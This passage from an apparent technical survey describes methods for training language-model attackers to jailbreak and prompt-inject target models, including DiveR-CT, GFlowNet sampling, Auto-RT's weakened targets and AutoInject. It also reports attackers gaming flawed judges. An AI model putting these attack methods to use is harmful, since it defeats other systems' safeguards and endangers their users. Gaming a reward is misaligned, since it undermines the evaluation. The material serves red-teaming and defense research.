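Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, kept the novelty rewards but stopped maximizing success. They argue that a red teamer has little reason to prefer an attack that the judge scores at 0.96 to one that it scores at 0.83. In their method the attacker only has to reach a required average score, which leaves more room to pursue variety. Write *s*(*z*) for the judge's probability that a reply is unsafe, *c* for the required average, and *N*(*x*, *y*) for the novelty rewards, entropy bonus and KL penalty together. Training then solves

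$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[N(x,y)+\lambda\,(s(z)-c)\big]$$

The multiplier λ, which sets the weight on success, rises while the average score is below *c* and falls once the average is above it. A second constraint of the same form keeps the attacks readable. With *c* at 0.7, strategies A and B would both score high enough, so the more novel one would be preferred.

The requirement applies to the average score, so an attacker can also meet it by mixing near-certain successes with novel failures. The results suggest that this happened. With *c* at 0.7, only 69 percent of the attacks scored above 0.5, whereas all of them would have if each had scored about 0.7.

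Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the cosine novelty reward. After *t* attacks, one more near-copy of the latest attack can lower the reward by at most 2/(*t* + 1), which shrinks toward zero as the history grows. Suppose that after 100,000 attacks, an attacker finds an outlier whose average similarity to them is 0.2. After 1,000 copies of the outlier, the average has risen only to about 0.21, so the attacker can keep repeating it and lose almost no reward. DiveR-CT instead averages over the 16 most similar past attacks. Once the attacker has made 16 copies, they fill that average, and the reward is close to its minimum.

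They compared the methods with an instruction-following GPT-2 as both attacker and target, and adjusted the curiosity method's weight on success so that its success rates matched DiveR-CT's. The last two columns of the table cover only successful attacks. Wording diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so higher numbers mean more variety in both columns.

| Method | ASR | Wording diversity | Embedding distance |
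|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity, high weight on success | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, medium weight | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, low weight | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

DiveR-CT was ahead at every level, but its gains were clearest in wording at the highest success rate and small in embedding distance. Curiosity accounted for most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning. Giving the curiosity method the 16-neighbor reward made its attacks more varied, though still less so than DiveR-CT's, which suggests that both of Zhao and colleagues' changes contributed.

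The adjustable weight was more useful when the target changed. Against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply at its default weights, while DiveR-CT succeeded more often and with more varied attacks. During training, DiveR-CT's success rate rose and fell around the required level. Zhao and colleagues think each dip works as a small reset, after which the attacker succeeds again with new topics.

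They also tested whether variety helps the defender by fine-tuning copies of the GPT-2 target to refuse each method's successful attacks. On sets of attacks from other sources, the copy trained on attacks from DiveR-CT resisted best, the one trained on attacks from the curiosity method came second, and the one trained on attacks from plain reinforcement learning came third. This is better evidence for novelty rewards than the diversity scores are, because the attackers were not trained to do well on this test.

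DiveR-CT still relies on a general classifier and on measures that cannot separate an attack's strategy from its subject. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training, DiveR-CT held up better than its rivals, but the classifiers made obvious mistakes. For example, the published successes of plain reinforcement learning against the Llama models include polite refusals that the judge rated 64 to 83 percent likely to be toxic. Five of the ten published DiveR-CT attacks on GPT-2 also use much the same framing and differ mainly in subject.

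## Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Novelty rewards discourage repetition, but training still seeks the highest total reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so an attack that earns half as much reward as another should appear half as often. Researchers have used GFlowNets to design drug molecules and biological sequences, where they also want many good candidates. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to red teaming.

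### How a GFlowNet learns

Suppose only three attacks are possible, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. Plain reward maximization would settle on the first. A GFlowNet should write the three attacks 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, which is each one's share of the total reward, 10. This total is the normalizing constant, *Z*. The attacker has the right probabilities when

$$Z\,\pi_\theta(y)=R(y)$$

for every attack *y*. GFlowNet researchers call this condition trajectory balance, because the model builds each output in a sequence of steps, its trajectory. In a language model, the steps are tokens. Training reduces the loss

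$$\mathcal{L}(y)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi_\theta(y)}{R(y)}\right)^2$$

If the attacker currently writes the three attacks 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time, multiplying these probabilities by *Z* gives 8, 1.5 and 0.5. The first number is higher than that attack's reward of 6, so training makes the attack less likely even though it earns the most. The other two attacks are half as common as they should be, so training makes them more likely.

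Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the training program learns an estimate of *Z* along with the attacker's weights. If the estimate were 5, half the true value, even an attacker with perfect probabilities would seem to write each attack half as often as it should, and training would raise the probability of every attack in the batch. These changes cancel out over many samples, but in a small batch they favor whatever the attacker happened to write.

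The balance condition applies to any attack, regardless of its source. The attacker can therefore learn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of earlier attempts, which is valuable when successes are rare. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh attacks instead.

### Two temperatures

Lee and colleagues defined the reward as

$$R(y)=s(y)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where *s*(*y*) is the geometric mean of the judge's scores for five replies from the target. The temperature β sets how much success matters, and γ sets how much it matters that the reference model finds the attack natural. They used β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

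With γ at 1, this is the same formula as the KL-penalized optimum in the worked example, with log *s* as the reward. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, likewise treat the two methods as different ways of training toward one distribution. Proportional sampling therefore doesn't automatically protect a weaker strategy. Suppose the judge scores replies to strategy A at 0.9, replies to B at 0.8 and refusals at 0.01. Starting from the proportions in the worked example, and ignoring C, the ideal attacker would write:

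| β | Attacks that fail | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 76% | 24% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Here β = 0.1 works well, but the scores of real replies vary. At that temperature, an attack that scores 0.9 on four replies and 0.01 on the fifth should appear about 8,100 times less often than an equally natural attack that scores 0.9 on all five. If two equally natural attacks both fail, and the judge scores the refusals at 0.01 for one and 0.02 for the other, the second should appear 1,024 times as often as the first. Small errors by the judge therefore greatly change how often the attacker should produce each attack.

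Lee and colleagues found the two temperatures, β and γ, hard to balance. If β is too small, the attacker tends to produce unnatural text that exploits the judge's errors. If γ is too small, it writes natural text that doesn't succeed. They give three examples that the judge scored nearly perfectly, with log-probabilities of about −26, −83 and −88 under the reference model. With γ at 1, the attacker should produce the first more than 10<sup>26</sup> times as often as the last, even though the judge scores them about equally.

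### Retraining on the collected successes

Lee and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the attacker and assigned it no goals. Before the GFlowNet stage, they trained it on 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. The GFlowNet's attacks were successful and varied against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, two targets with little safety training. Only 11.6 percent succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a safety-trained Google model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the safety training had made rewards too sparse.

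They fixed this with a second stage. They saved every attack from training that passed thresholds for success and naturalness, then trained a copy of the model from before GFlowNet training to imitate those attacks. The success rate on Gemma-2b-it rose to 85.2 percent. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

The retrained attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, because every saved attack counts equally. Like DiveR-CT, the second stage treats success as a requirement to meet. It also turns the variety the attacker showed throughout training into a policy that red teamers can reuse. When Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1, the GFlowNet alone lost either success or variety, while the retrained attacker's results changed much less.

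The GFlowNet is still needed to find the attacks. It collected 9,021 successful attacks against Llama-2-7b-chat, while PPO with novelty rewards found none and so provided no examples to imitate.

Lee and colleagues also tested the attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it on ten other models. The REINFORCE attacker had succeeded 98 percent of the time on Gemma-2b-it, but it failed completely on nine of the ten. The retrained attacker succeeded 23 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. Neither attacker had trained against these models, so the result is good evidence that the retrained attacker's attacks vary in a useful way.

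A GFlowNet has to find attacks that earn rewards before it can balance them, so this stage can still collapse when the target refuses nearly everything. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) saw this in *HarmAug* while testing a small judge meant to make red teaming cheaper. The target refused most attacks, so rewards became sparse and the attacker converged on a few prompts. The researchers used the same retraining stage to recover.

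In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, a separate group (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the large gain in success. They trained a Qwen3-1.7b attacker against Gemma3-4b. Supervised training alone gave a success rate of 8 percent, and adding both of Lee and colleagues' stages raised it to 79 percent. The average cosine similarity between attacks fell only from 0.62 to 0.54, and Ozcam and colleagues list high similarity as a remaining weakness.

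### Making old attacks stop working

*Active Attacks* (ICML 2026) reports that even the GFlowNet attacker tends to stay with whatever it finds first. The paper's GFlowNet examples for one target all fall under a single category of harm, privacy. These attacks were worded differently enough to look varied when measured by embedding distance, so the paper adds a measure that compares attacks by the category of harm a safety classifier assigns.

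Their remedy is to fine-tune the target after each round of training to refuse the attacks found so far, so those attacks stop earning rewards. They also reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on the successful attacks from every round.

In the worked example, the reset returns B to its original frequency at a point when A no longer works, but it doesn't help with a strategy like C.

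The main experiment tested how well fine-tuning a target on one method's attacks protects it against the other's. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on attacks from the plain GFlowNet, 31.28 percent of the new method's attacks still got through. When they fine-tuned a copy on the new method's attacks instead, only 0.07 percent of the plain GFlowNet's attacks did. The paper emphasizes the ratio of these numbers, more than 400, but it means little because the denominator is so close to zero. The 31 percent is more informative, though its standard deviation across three runs was about 26 points. The average over four target models was 28 percent.

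The extra fine-tuning added only 6 percent to training time. It also helped REINFORCE and PPO with novelty rewards, so the benefit doesn't depend on proportional sampling. It requires a target that the red teamer can retrain, so it can't be used to test a finished system through queries alone. GPT-Red later trained an attacker and its defenders together at much larger scale.

The judge mislabeled some attacks as successes. One published example is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the target answered helpfully. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the target to refuse harmless questions. The fine-tuned model did about as well as before on six general benchmarks, including tests of science and arithmetic, but none of them measures unnecessary refusals.

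### Removing the estimate of *Z*

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame much of the collapse on errors in the estimate of *Z*. They avoid it by comparing attacks in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(y_1,y_2)=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

In the three-attack example, the attacker wrote the first attack 5.3 times as often as the second, but the first attack's reward was only twice as high. Training can correct that ratio even if the total reward is unknown. Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance if the attacker gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

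They also mask noisy comparisons by ignoring any pair whose rewards are too close together. At their main setting, a pair counts only if the larger reward is at least 1.65 times the smaller. The mask therefore ignores a pair with judge scores of 0.6 and 0.9 but keeps one with scores of 0.01 and 0.02.

In the main experiment, each method wrote 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. To count distinct successes, Kwon and colleagues grouped successful attacks with similar embeddings.

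| Method | ASR | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The plain GFlowNet produced about 54 successful attacks for each distinct one, and Stable-GFlowNet produced about seven. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5 percent of the time against a copy of the target fine-tuned on the plain GFlowNet's attacks, while the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded only 0.03 percent of the time against a copy fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's. The comparison did not include *Active Attacks*, and the plain GFlowNet may have lacked Lee and colleagues' retraining stage.

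Like pairwise comparison, averaging over a batch avoids the need for a learned estimate of *Z*. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a batch average in experiments that included red teaming. When Kwon and colleagues tried one, it found 106 distinct attacks with a success rate of 91.4 percent. Pairwise comparison found 108 with a success rate of 82.9 percent, and the learned estimate found only 67. Comparing all pairs in a batch gives exactly twice the loss of the batch-average method, so the difference in success rate between those two is probably due to variation between runs.

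Adding the mask raised the count from 108 to 121. The full method's count had a standard deviation of about 13 across three runs, so the mask's benefit is uncertain. The gain from dropping the learned estimate is much clearer.

A strategy can disappear even without *Z*. Kwon and colleagues show that when both attacks in a pair come from the current attacker, the average update has the same structure as RLOO, a relatively simple reinforcement learning method. A strategy that the attacker has stopped using then contributes nothing to the update unless the replay buffer still contains it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) raises a related objection to FlowRL, a similar method for training models to reason. FlowRL still minimizes the KL divergence from the model to the ideal distribution, which penalizes the model only slightly for leaving out something that distribution includes.

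Sinha and colleagues propose another way to sample outcomes in proportion to reward, which is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability. A common success then earns less than an equally good rare one, and the KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) pursues the same goal for outcomes that vary continuously. In red teaming, a strategy's total probability would be hard to calculate because the strategy can be worded in countless ways.

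### How much depends on the reward

GFlowNets reduce collapse, but they shift much of the difficulty to reward design. Kwon and colleagues found no successful attacks when they used the judge's score alone, with either the learned *Z* or pairwise comparison. The judge scored gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3, and the attacker converged on it. This is roughly the expected result of proportional sampling, though Kwon and colleagues describe it as getting stuck in a local minimum. Strings of gibberish vastly outnumber successful attacks, so together they hold most of the total reward even if each one has a low reward.

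Multiplying the reward by the attack's probability under the reference model keeps out gibberish, but also keeps the attacker close to what that model already writes. With this reward, the learned-*Z* method found 14 distinct attacks. Kwon and colleagues replaced the multiplication with a filter that checks only an attack's few least likely tokens and gives no reward if they are too improbable. This raised the count to 67 with no change to the loss, and switching to pairwise comparison then raised it to 108. With the original reward, the same switch raised the count only from 14 to 20, so most of the improvement depended on the new reward.

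No training loss can correct a judge that rewards the wrong thing. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge, their attacker learned to provoke polite refusals. The classifier scored the published examples between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe replies, scored them at 0.02 or less. In *HarmAug*, attackers trained with either of two older classifiers as the judge earned an average reward of 0.84 during training, but their attacks averaged 0.00 when a newer version of Llama-Guard rescored them.

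## Making success less rare: weakened targets and partial credit

The methods so far mostly change what an attacker does with its successes, but an attacker has few successes to learn from when its target refuses nearly everything. Researchers can give it more to learn from by letting it practice on an easier target or by giving failed attacks partial credit. Both are forms of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to the task's own to guide learning.

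When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, partial credit can restore the gradient by scoring some failures higher than others, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) explains.

### Practicing on a weakened target

*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker into two language models. The first writes a strategy, which is a general instruction for rewording requests, and the second applies it to a particular harmful request. Both are Vicuna-7B models, but PPO trains only the strategy writer. Liu and colleagues expected success to be especially rare in this setting because strategies have little in common with one another, so finding one that works gives few hints about others.

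Liu and colleagues scored each method by the average success rate of the 100 strategies that did best on a set of test requests. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, plain reinforcement learning scored 0.50 percent, barely more than the 0.45 percent from sending the requests unchanged. Prompting the attacker with four example strategies, without any training, scored 6.84 percent. They say that an attacker that almost never succeeds optimizes for the other parts of its reward, such as variety. The results fit this explanation, since the strategies from plain reinforcement learning were more varied than the prompted ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.74, but almost none of them worked.

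Auto-RT, their method, scored 13.50 percent. It tries each attack on both the real target and a weakened copy, and adds the two verdicts:

$$R_s=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the weakened target refuses}\\ 1 & \text{if only the weakened target complies}\\ 2 & \text{if both comply}\end{cases}$$

The formula leaves out attacks that work on the real target but not on the weakened one, because Liu and colleagues found few of them.

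In the worked example, increasing the success rate from 0.5 to 25 percent raised the share of groups with both successes and failures from 3 to 82 percent. Weakening the target can have a similar effect. Auto-RT uses PPO rather than GRPO, but it also needs rewards that vary. Jailbreak-R1 also trains against weakened targets, in stages. RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker, trains against an easier model alongside the real target.

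The copy can also be too weak. If it complied with 98 percent of attacks, only about 11 percent of groups of six would contain both successes and failures, and nearly every attack, however poor, would earn at least 1. Heavy weakening may change the model so much that its weaknesses no longer resemble the target's.

To choose a copy, Liu and colleagues made a series of them, each with less safety training left than the one before, and tried the same attacks on all of them. If weakening only made a model refuse less, an attack that worked on one copy would also work on every weaker copy, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose an attack's results, from the real target to the weakest copy, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means the attack worked and 0 means it failed. The third model is the "first inverse", the first one on which the attack works even though it fails on weaker models. A model's First Inverse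 Rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first inverse. Liu and colleagues pick the last copy before this rate rises sharply, because they take the rise as a sign that weakening has begun to disrupt the model in other ways.

They tested six copies of each of six targets, and this rule picked the copy that led to the most successful attacks. Copies weaker than that one gave no further improvement. The researcher still has to decide what counts as a sharp rise.

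A tester may not need the target's weights. Liu and colleagues made weakened versions of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by putting examples in the models' prompts instead of retraining them. Auto-RT scored 14.88 and 14.47 percent on these targets, compared with 4.99 and 4.53 percent for plain reinforcement learning.

### Ending unpromising attempts early

Auto-RT's other change is early termination. Before sending an attack to the target, the training program checks that the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and that the reworded request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the program ends the attempt with a penalty, without querying the target. If both checks pass, the reward depends only on whether the attack works, so the attacker can't make up for failed attacks by being more original. DiveR-CT does the reverse, requiring a certain level of success and then rewarding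 variety.

The table shows the success rates with each change alone and with both. It includes the three targets on which plain reinforcement learning did worst, the three on which it did best, and R2D2, a model trained to resist adversarial attacks. The last row gives the average over all 16 targets in the main experiment.

| Target | Prompting with examples | Plain RL | Early termination only | Weakened target only | Both (Auto-RT) |
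|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.84% | 0.50% | 0.62% | 8.20% | 13.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.88% | 2.05% | 2.46% | 6.80% | 11.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.64% | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| R2D2 | 27.18% | 8.60% | 9.07% | 9.80% | 12.45% |
| Yi 9B | 28.06% | 39.75% | 49.20% | 44.00% | 49.20% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.54% | 44.20% | 48.13% | 47.00% | 52.65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.74% | 44.85% | 44.80% | 44.70% | 44.80% |
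| Average of 16 | 21.3% | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% | 38.4% |

The weakened target helped most where success was rarest, as one would expect if rare rewards were the main obstacle there. Early termination alone did slightly better than the weakened target alone where plain reinforcement learning already succeeded often. On average, the two changes together added more than the sum of their separate gains. Early termination alone and the full method have identical success rates on four of the 16 targets, including Yi 9B and Gemma 2 9B, which is unlikely for separate training runs.

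The 2025 abstract reports success rates 16.63 percent higher than those of existing methods, which matches the average gain over plain reinforcement learning in percentage points. The conference version, *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), renames early termination "Dynamic Strategy Pruning". Its abstract describes the 16.63 figure as a maximum, but the 2025 results include a gain of 42 points on Gemma 2 2B.

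Auto-RT only tied with plain reinforcement learning on Gemma 2 9B, and on R2D2, prompting with examples succeeded more than twice as often as Auto-RT. Imitation, which fine-tunes the attacker on strategies that have already worked, also did better than Auto-RT on R2D2 and slightly better on Mistral 7B. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, averaged a 55 percent success rate across the 16 targets. In this comparison, starting with known attacks helped more than a denser reward.

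The weakened target also made attacks more repetitive. The 2025 paper states that both changes improve variety, but its results support this only for early termination. Strategies found with the weakened target alone were more similar to one another than those from plain reinforcement learning on 11 of the 16 targets, equally similar on two and less similar on three. Early termination alone and the full method each made strategies less similar on 13 targets. More frequent rewards seem to have helped the attacker find strategies that worked, while the variety check kept it from settling on a few of them.

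Liu and colleagues also ran a second round, in which they defended each target against the first round's strategies and attacked it again. They conclude that the weakened target matters most in this round, but the support is modest, since using it alone beat using early termination alone on ten of the 16 models. The results are also hard to interpret. With early termination alone, the attacker did better against the defended target than against the original on 13 models, and on Llama 2 7B its success rate rose from 0.62 to 14.36 percent. A defense should not make a model easier to attack, so either these defenses did some damage or results vary a lot between runs.

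### When shaping changes the best attack

Suppose attack X always works on the weakened target but never on the real one, while attack Y works on both targets 40 percent of the time and otherwise fails on both. Under Auto-RT's reward, X's average reward is 1 and Y's is 0.8. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.04 writes X about 150 times as often as Y, even though only Y ever works on the real target.

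Giving half credit for success against the weakened target would fix this case, since X would earn 0.5 and Y 0.6. But if Y worked only 10 percent of the time, the credit would have to be below about 0.11. The rarer real success is, the less partial credit it takes to mislead the attacker, and partial credit is used because real success is rare.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged whatever the task. Give every state *s* a number φ(*s*), called its potential, and reward each move from *s* to *s*′ by

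$$F(s,s')=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

so that moving backward costs exactly what moving forward earned. Careless shaping lacks this property. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again on every lap. With a potential, a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task.

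This guarantee is of limited use in red teaming when successful attacks are rare. When an attacker writes one token at a time, the state is the text so far, and the added rewards sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every attack on a given goal starts from the same state. For the guarantee to hold, every finished attack must also end at the same potential, so all attacks receive the same total, which cancels out of GRPO's advantage. Potentials may help PPO assign credit to tokens within an attack, but they can't rank one failed attack above another. Any score that does rank them could change which attack is best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not based on a potential, which is why they chose the weakened copy carefully.

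Shaping can reduce variety even when it doesn't change which attack is best. If two strategies work equally well on the real target but one earns 0.1 more from the weakened target, the optimal policy favors that one as strongly as it favored A over B in the worked example. This may partly explain why the weakened target made Auto-RT's strategies more alike.

The obvious precaution is to give partial credit a small weight. Under GRPO, this still gives full guidance when every attack in a group fails, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six failed attacks earn partial credit of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.06, their advantages are the same as if they had earned 0.1 up to 0.6. Once a group contains a success, the partial credit has little influence. The drawback is that GRPO also enlarges meaningless differences, so a noisy score can push the attacker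 in random directions for as long as its attacks keep failing.

### A direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on four small models, with five training runs for each. Their attacker is a small neural network, not a language model. At each step it chooses one of five general edits, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate language model applies the edit to a jailbreak template. The program starts with a collection of human-written templates and adds new ones that succeed.

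The dense reward measures how close the target's replies are in meaning to reference answers. The sparse reward counts only replies whose cosine similarity to the reference exceeds 0.7. The table gives success rates with 95 percent confidence intervals. Its second column shows how often the unmodified requests counted as successes.

| Target | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
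| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The sparse reward's lead on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya is large compared with the uncertainty, but the dense reward's lead on the Llama models is less certain. If the runs are independent, it is about 4 points, give or take 6, on the 1B model and about 4, give or take 3, on the 3B model. Intervals from only five runs also tend to be too narrow. The dense reward's clearest advantage is consistency, since its intervals are narrower on all four targets.

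Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards do worse on targets that refuse more often, because the attacker rarely gets feedback. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it resisted the unmodified requests about as often as Llama-3.2-1B did, yet the sparse reward did far better on it. A second experiment supports the explanation more strongly. When they added safeguard models that block harmful prompts and replies, which makes success rarer, the dense reward did better for every combination of target and safeguard. But these runs were limited to 10,000 steps, which might favor whichever reward the attacker learns from faster.

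The reward definitions may explain some of the results. According to the paper's appendix, the sparse reward is the share of replies that exceed the similarity threshold and contain no refusal words, so the sparse attacker trained on almost exactly the measure the researchers later used to test it. The appendix defines the dense reward by the most similar reply in a batch of questions, although the main text describes an average. Under the appendix's definition, an attacker gains nothing by improving its second-best reply, even though the test counts every reply that passes.

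Similarity to a reference answer is also an imperfect measure of harm. In the paper's one detailed example, an intermediate attack scored 0.78 but failed. The final attack scored 0.93, yet much of the published reply is conventional safety advice. A dense reward based on similarity would be high for both attacks.

These experiments provide little evidence about the hardest cases, because success was never very rare. Even at the lowest success rate for unmodified requests, 13.8 percent, a group of six attempts would include at least one success about 59 percent of the time. The fixed menu of edits and the hand-written templates also spare the attacker much of the search a language model would have to do. When the researchers doubled the menu to ten edits, adding five that earlier work had found effective, the attacker did worse. The best possible policy can't be worse with the larger menu,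 since it includes all the original edits, but the attacker had more to explore with the same amount of training.

Two further tests show that the effect of shaping is hard to predict. Adding a large bonus for reaching a similarity threshold made no measurable difference on three targets and slightly hurt on Qwen3-4B. Subtracting 1 from every dense reward lowered success, even though it doesn't change how replies rank against each other. This is possibly because the program chooses its starting templates partly by their past rewards. When every reward is negative, it would favor untried templates over those that have worked best.

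### Comparing each attack with the best so far

AutoInject, from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), gives partial credit without a weakened target or a reference answer. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker to write a short suffix for a prompt injection. The suffix follows a fixed, human-written message, so the attacker doesn't have to invent the whole attack. AutoInject trains separately on each pair of user task and injected goal in AgentDojo, with at most 260 queries to the target.

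For each new suffix, another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares it with the best suffix so far and estimates the probability *p* that the new one is more likely to work. The full reward is

$$R=0.7\,s+0.3\,u+\gamma\,p$$

where *s* is 1 if the target carried out the injected action and *u* is 1 if it also completed the user's original task. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 once training has used half the query budget.

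Chen and colleagues tested each part on AgentDojo's banking tasks, against one easy and one hard target. Because AutoInject can try many suffixes on each task, these success rates are closer to ASR@260 than to ASR@1.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without comparisons | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

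The comparisons made little difference on the easy target. On GPT-5-nano, they added nearly 12 points when the attacker was training but only 2 when its weights were frozen, so they helped mainly by giving the attacker something to learn from, and much less by helping it pick the best suffix. This is good evidence for partial credit where success is rare. The untrained attacker never succeeded on about 83 percent of the GPT-5-nano tasks, and it would learn nothing from a success-only reward on tasks like those.

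The comparison model compares two suffixes by their text alone, without the target's response, so the attacker learns to write what that model finds persuasive, which may not be what works. Some of AutoInject's successful suffixes look like nonsense. Suffixes built around the same odd word kept recurring, and one of them worked on 70 of 949 task combinations against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues think the attacker may have picked up the pattern from examples in its own prompt. If so, the dense reward didn't stop it from repeating an accidental feature of those examples.

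Early in training, the formula can also rank a failure above a success. A failed suffix that leaves the user's task intact and gets *p* = 0.9 scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02, while a successful one that disrupts the task and gets *p* = 0.3 scores 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.94. This can't happen after 30 percent of the budget, when γ drops to 0.3. But the algorithm as printed keeps the best suffix's old score, so a failure that scored 1.02 early on could remain the one that new suffixes are compared with, even after the attacker finds a suffix that works but disrupts the user's task.

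Lowering γ has no effect in a group where every suffix fails with the same *u*, because GRPO's scaling cancels the weight. The schedule matters only when outcomes within a group differ, which is when the attacker has better information to learn from.

### The cost of partial credit

Dense rewards take extra computation. Auto-RT needs a second model's reply to every attack that passes its checks, and AutoInject needs a comparison model, whose calls don't count toward the 260 queries. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this extra computation on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points and had the model complete it several times from each point. A step earned credit if it raised the share of completions that reached the right answer.

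After the same number of updates, this dense reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points in accuracy. But the extra completions made up 91 percent of the text the model generated, so the number of tokens that allowed 584 updates with ordinary GRPO allowed only 50 with the dense reward. At equal tokens, the dense reward ended 14.3 points behind, and at equal training time, 7.8 points behind.

In a separate test, a heavily weighted version lost 12.4 points even with the same number of updates. Accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent during training, although the reward still pointed almost exactly in the direction that would improve accuracy, according to an independent estimate. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimized the reward, because its KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of models trained with a small weight. Checking that partial credit points in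 the right direction at the start therefore doesn't show that a large weight is safe.

The comparison with red teaming is loose, because Singh and colleagues' model already solved a fair share of its problems, which gave ordinary GRPO plenty to learn from. Their reward would be little help to an attacker whose completions almost all fail. When 97 percent of groups provide no learning signal, partial credit might be worth using even if it takes a lot of computation. The ablations by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't settle whether it is, because the versions with denser rewards also used more computation.

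## Jailbreak-R1: training with and without prior attack examples

Weakened targets and partial credit help an attacker learn more from the attacks it already writes, but they don't show it strategies it never tries. One remedy is a cold start, which is supervised training on example attacks before reinforcement learning begins. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1 with a cold start of about 2,000 examples and a second version of the same attacker, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, without one.

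### What an untrained attacker lacks

Researchers who say an attacker lacks knowledge may mean that it knows few strategies, that its attacks stray from the goal, or that it refuses to write attacks. Only the first problem requires examples of other people's attacks.

Refusal is common because most attackers start out as chat models with safety training. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers to write all their messages for a conversation in advance. A Llama-3.2-3B attacker kept refusing, so it learned nothing from reinforcement learning. It learned steadily after being fine-tuned on attacks it had written itself, in a setup that kept it from refusing. Those attacks contained no outside strategies, so refusal, rather than missing attack knowledge, had kept the model from learning.

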